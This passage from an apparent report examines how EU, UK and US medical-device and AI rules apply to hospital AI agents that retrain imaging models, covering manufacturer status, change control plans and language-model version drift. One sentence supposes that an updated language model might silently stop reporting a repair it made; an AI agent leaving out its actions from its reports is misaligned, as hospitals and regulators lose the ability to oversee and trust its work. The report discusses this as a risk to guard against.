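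- It reviews experience from clinical use, corrects problems and gives the authorities information on request.

The condition about equivalent devices could rule out many agent-built models, since companies already sell AI for tasks such as detecting common findings on chest radiographs. A hospital would need evidence that these products do not work well enough for its patients. Cost savings and convenience would not count. The condition would be easier to meet with a model for a rare disease or an unusual scanner.

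Because the hospital must follow its documentation, it must update its description of the manufacturing process every time the agent writes a different training program for an update. An execution trace would help, but it records what happened, not why the process is suitable. Sharing the trained model with a hospital in another legal entity, even for free, would end the exemption.

It is less clear whether an in-house model is high-risk under the AI Act. Under a literal reading it is not, because the device route to high-risk status requires assessment by a notified body, and in-house devices are exempt from that assessment. The opposing argument is that the exemption does not change the danger to patients, so the same software should have the same status wherever it was made. The literal reading seems legally stronger, but it would not keep emergency triage models out of the high-risk category,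 because triage has its own entry on the high-risk list.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use. The 2002 regulations have generally not covered hospitals that make devices only for their own patients. In 2023 the British regulator, the MHRA, published principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. Rules better suited to generative AI are still in development, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, a report on an October 2026 conference.

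### Who is the manufacturer?

Suppose a radiologist types a request, the hospital's computers run an agent system bought from one company, and that system uses another company's language model. The result is a new pneumonia model. Each party could be seen as its manufacturer:

| Party | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Chose the purpose and accepted the result | Was acting for the hospital |
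| Hospital | Had the model made and put it into use | Made few of the technical decisions |
| Agent-system company | Wrote the tools, default settings and retraining rule | Sold a development tool and never saw the model |
| Language-model company | Its product made many of the choices | Supplied a general product with no medical purpose |

In Europe, the hospital is most likely the provider of a clinical model that its agent changes. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. The Act makes no exception for an organisation that left the technical decisions to software. On this reading, the agent is like any other production tool, and the hospital is responsible for checking what it makes.

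The regulatory position of a company that sells an agent system depends on what it promises the system will do. A company that sells a general tool for training image classifiers is probably not the manufacturer of every classifier its customers train. The case for treating its software as a device, or as part of one, is much stronger if it advertises a service that keeps a hospital's pneumonia model accurate. The US definition of a device includes components and accessories.

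US policy is more lenient towards individual doctors. Under its policy on device software, the FDA does not consider licensed practitioners to be manufacturers if they create software only for use in their own practice and do not promote it to others. The policy extends this to colleagues in a group practice. It is debatable whether it covers a model that a large hospital uses on every emergency patient. Such a hospital also could not use a change control plan unless it applied for authorisation, because the FDA authorises a plan only together with a device.

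If the agent fine-tunes a model the hospital bought, responsibility can move from the vendor to the hospital. Under EU device law, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations, and the AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. The hospital can avoid this if the vendor stays in charge of updates. In the US, the FDA allows plans with different updates for different sites, so a vendor could authorise local retraining within set limits. The vendor would then need access to each hospital's test results.

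The manufacturer of a model is not necessarily liable when a patient is harmed. Tzanis and colleagues write that the hospital, the developer or the user could be responsible for an agent's error, and that current law, including the AI Act, gives no specific guidance. They recommend clear contracts. A contract can settle who pays whom, but the hospital still has its duties to regulators and patients.

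### ReclAIm's 5% rule as a change control plan

*ReclAIm* presents the system as a step towards such processes, but acknowledges that the prototype lacks formal change-control specifications and version control linked to the models in use. To see how much is missing, suppose a manufacturer already has FDA authorisation for the cardiomegaly model and wants to turn the 5% rule into a plan.

| Part of the plan | What ReclAIm provides | What is missing |
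|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Fine-tune the model on new images | Device version, permitted scanners and patients, target performance, frequency, one site or all |
| Trigger | Any score falls by at least 5% | A main metric, a minimum number of patients, and checks for chance and software faults |
| Data | Folders of labelled images | Rules for selecting patients, the reference standard, and hidden test cases from other sites |
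| Retraining | Four strategies with default settings | A permitted strategy, a range for each setting, and what the agent may change after an error |
| Testing | New scores on the same monitoring images | New test patients, limits for acceptance, subgroups, and a comparison with the original and latest versions |
| Release | A new file beside the old one | Approval, a version number, notice to users, updated labelling, and criteria for rollback |
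| Impact assessment | A penalty meant to limit forgetting | Evidence that it works, and the combined risk of repeated updates |

The 5% rule covers only part of one row, because it determines when to start retraining but sets no standard for accepting the result. The trigger also needs replacing, since chance alone sets it off too often.

Setting an acceptance limit is harder than it looks. Suppose the plan requires the recall of each class to be no more than two percentage points below its original test score. The published results for the two retrained cardiomegaly models would then lead to these decisions:

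| Model and class | Original test recall | Lowest acceptable | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, class 0 | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.517 | 0.882 | Pass |
| InceptionV3, class 1 | 0.794 | 0.774 | 0.955 | 0.777 | Pass |
| VGG16, class 0 | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.819 | 0.834 | Fail |
| VGG16, class 1 | 0.851 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.825 | Fail |

InceptionV3 narrowly passes. If the plan required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the limit, it would fail even with 3,500 patients in class 1, because the interval would run from 0.763 to 0.791. It would also fail a rule that recall for either class must not fall below the current version's on the same images, since recall for class 1 dropped from 0.955 to 0.777. That rule would block a useful repair, because the current version found barely half of class 0. The manufacturer therefore has to decide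 beforehand how much recall for one class it will give up to improve recall for the other, and the FDA asks about this trade-off directly.

In the VGG16 case, the manufacturer would have to reject the new version, but the old one is also below the limit for both classes. The plan should therefore state what happens next, such as collecting more data, restricting the model's use or withdrawing it. Neither ReclAIm's comparison tool nor the published prompts specify when the hospital must stop using a model.

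Version control should keep the old model file and label each prediction with the version number of the model that made it, so that the hospital can find the affected patients if an update turns out to be faulty. The record for each version should include its test results and the name of the person who approved it. If sites receive different updates, each site needs its own version history.

### When the language model changes

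The agent that maintains a clinical model can change while the model stays the same. ReclAIm's developers accessed the language model under the name "openai/gpt-4.1", which contains no date. A supplier can point an undated name to a newer version without any change in the customer's software. The new version might interpret "significant decline" differently, choose another fine-tuning strategy or stop reporting a repair, and the hospital would see no difference until the next retraining.

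This changes the process that makes the device, though strictly it may not change the device itself, because the pneumonia model runs without the language model. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. It requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in production and in their quality system, and to revalidate it after changes where appropriate. If the agent can also deploy updates by itself, there is a good argument that it has become part of the device.

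The FDA's discussion paper addresses a related problem, devices that contain another company's language model. The law firm Hall Render writes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that such a model can affect version control and other safety features, while the device company may have little access to information about it. One idea in the discussion paper is that suppliers could voluntarily send confidential information about their models directly to the FDA. The device company would still have to show that its product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Monitoring may also need to cover the underlying model, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*.

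A manufacturer can prevent most silent changes by using a dated version of the language model and recording that version in every execution trace. Its contract with the supplier should require notice before the supplier alters or retires the version. A language model that runs on the hospital's own computers changes only when somebody replaces it, though it may be less capable.

Before switching versions, the manufacturer should run a fixed set of requests and compare every tool call and setting with the approved answers. The set should include vague requests, missing values, failed training runs and cases where the right decision is not to retrain. The manufacturer would need about 300 representative requests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such requests fail. ReclAIm's 59 additional prompts would be a start, but nearly all describe jobs the agent should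 carry out, so they would hardly test whether a new version stops when it should.
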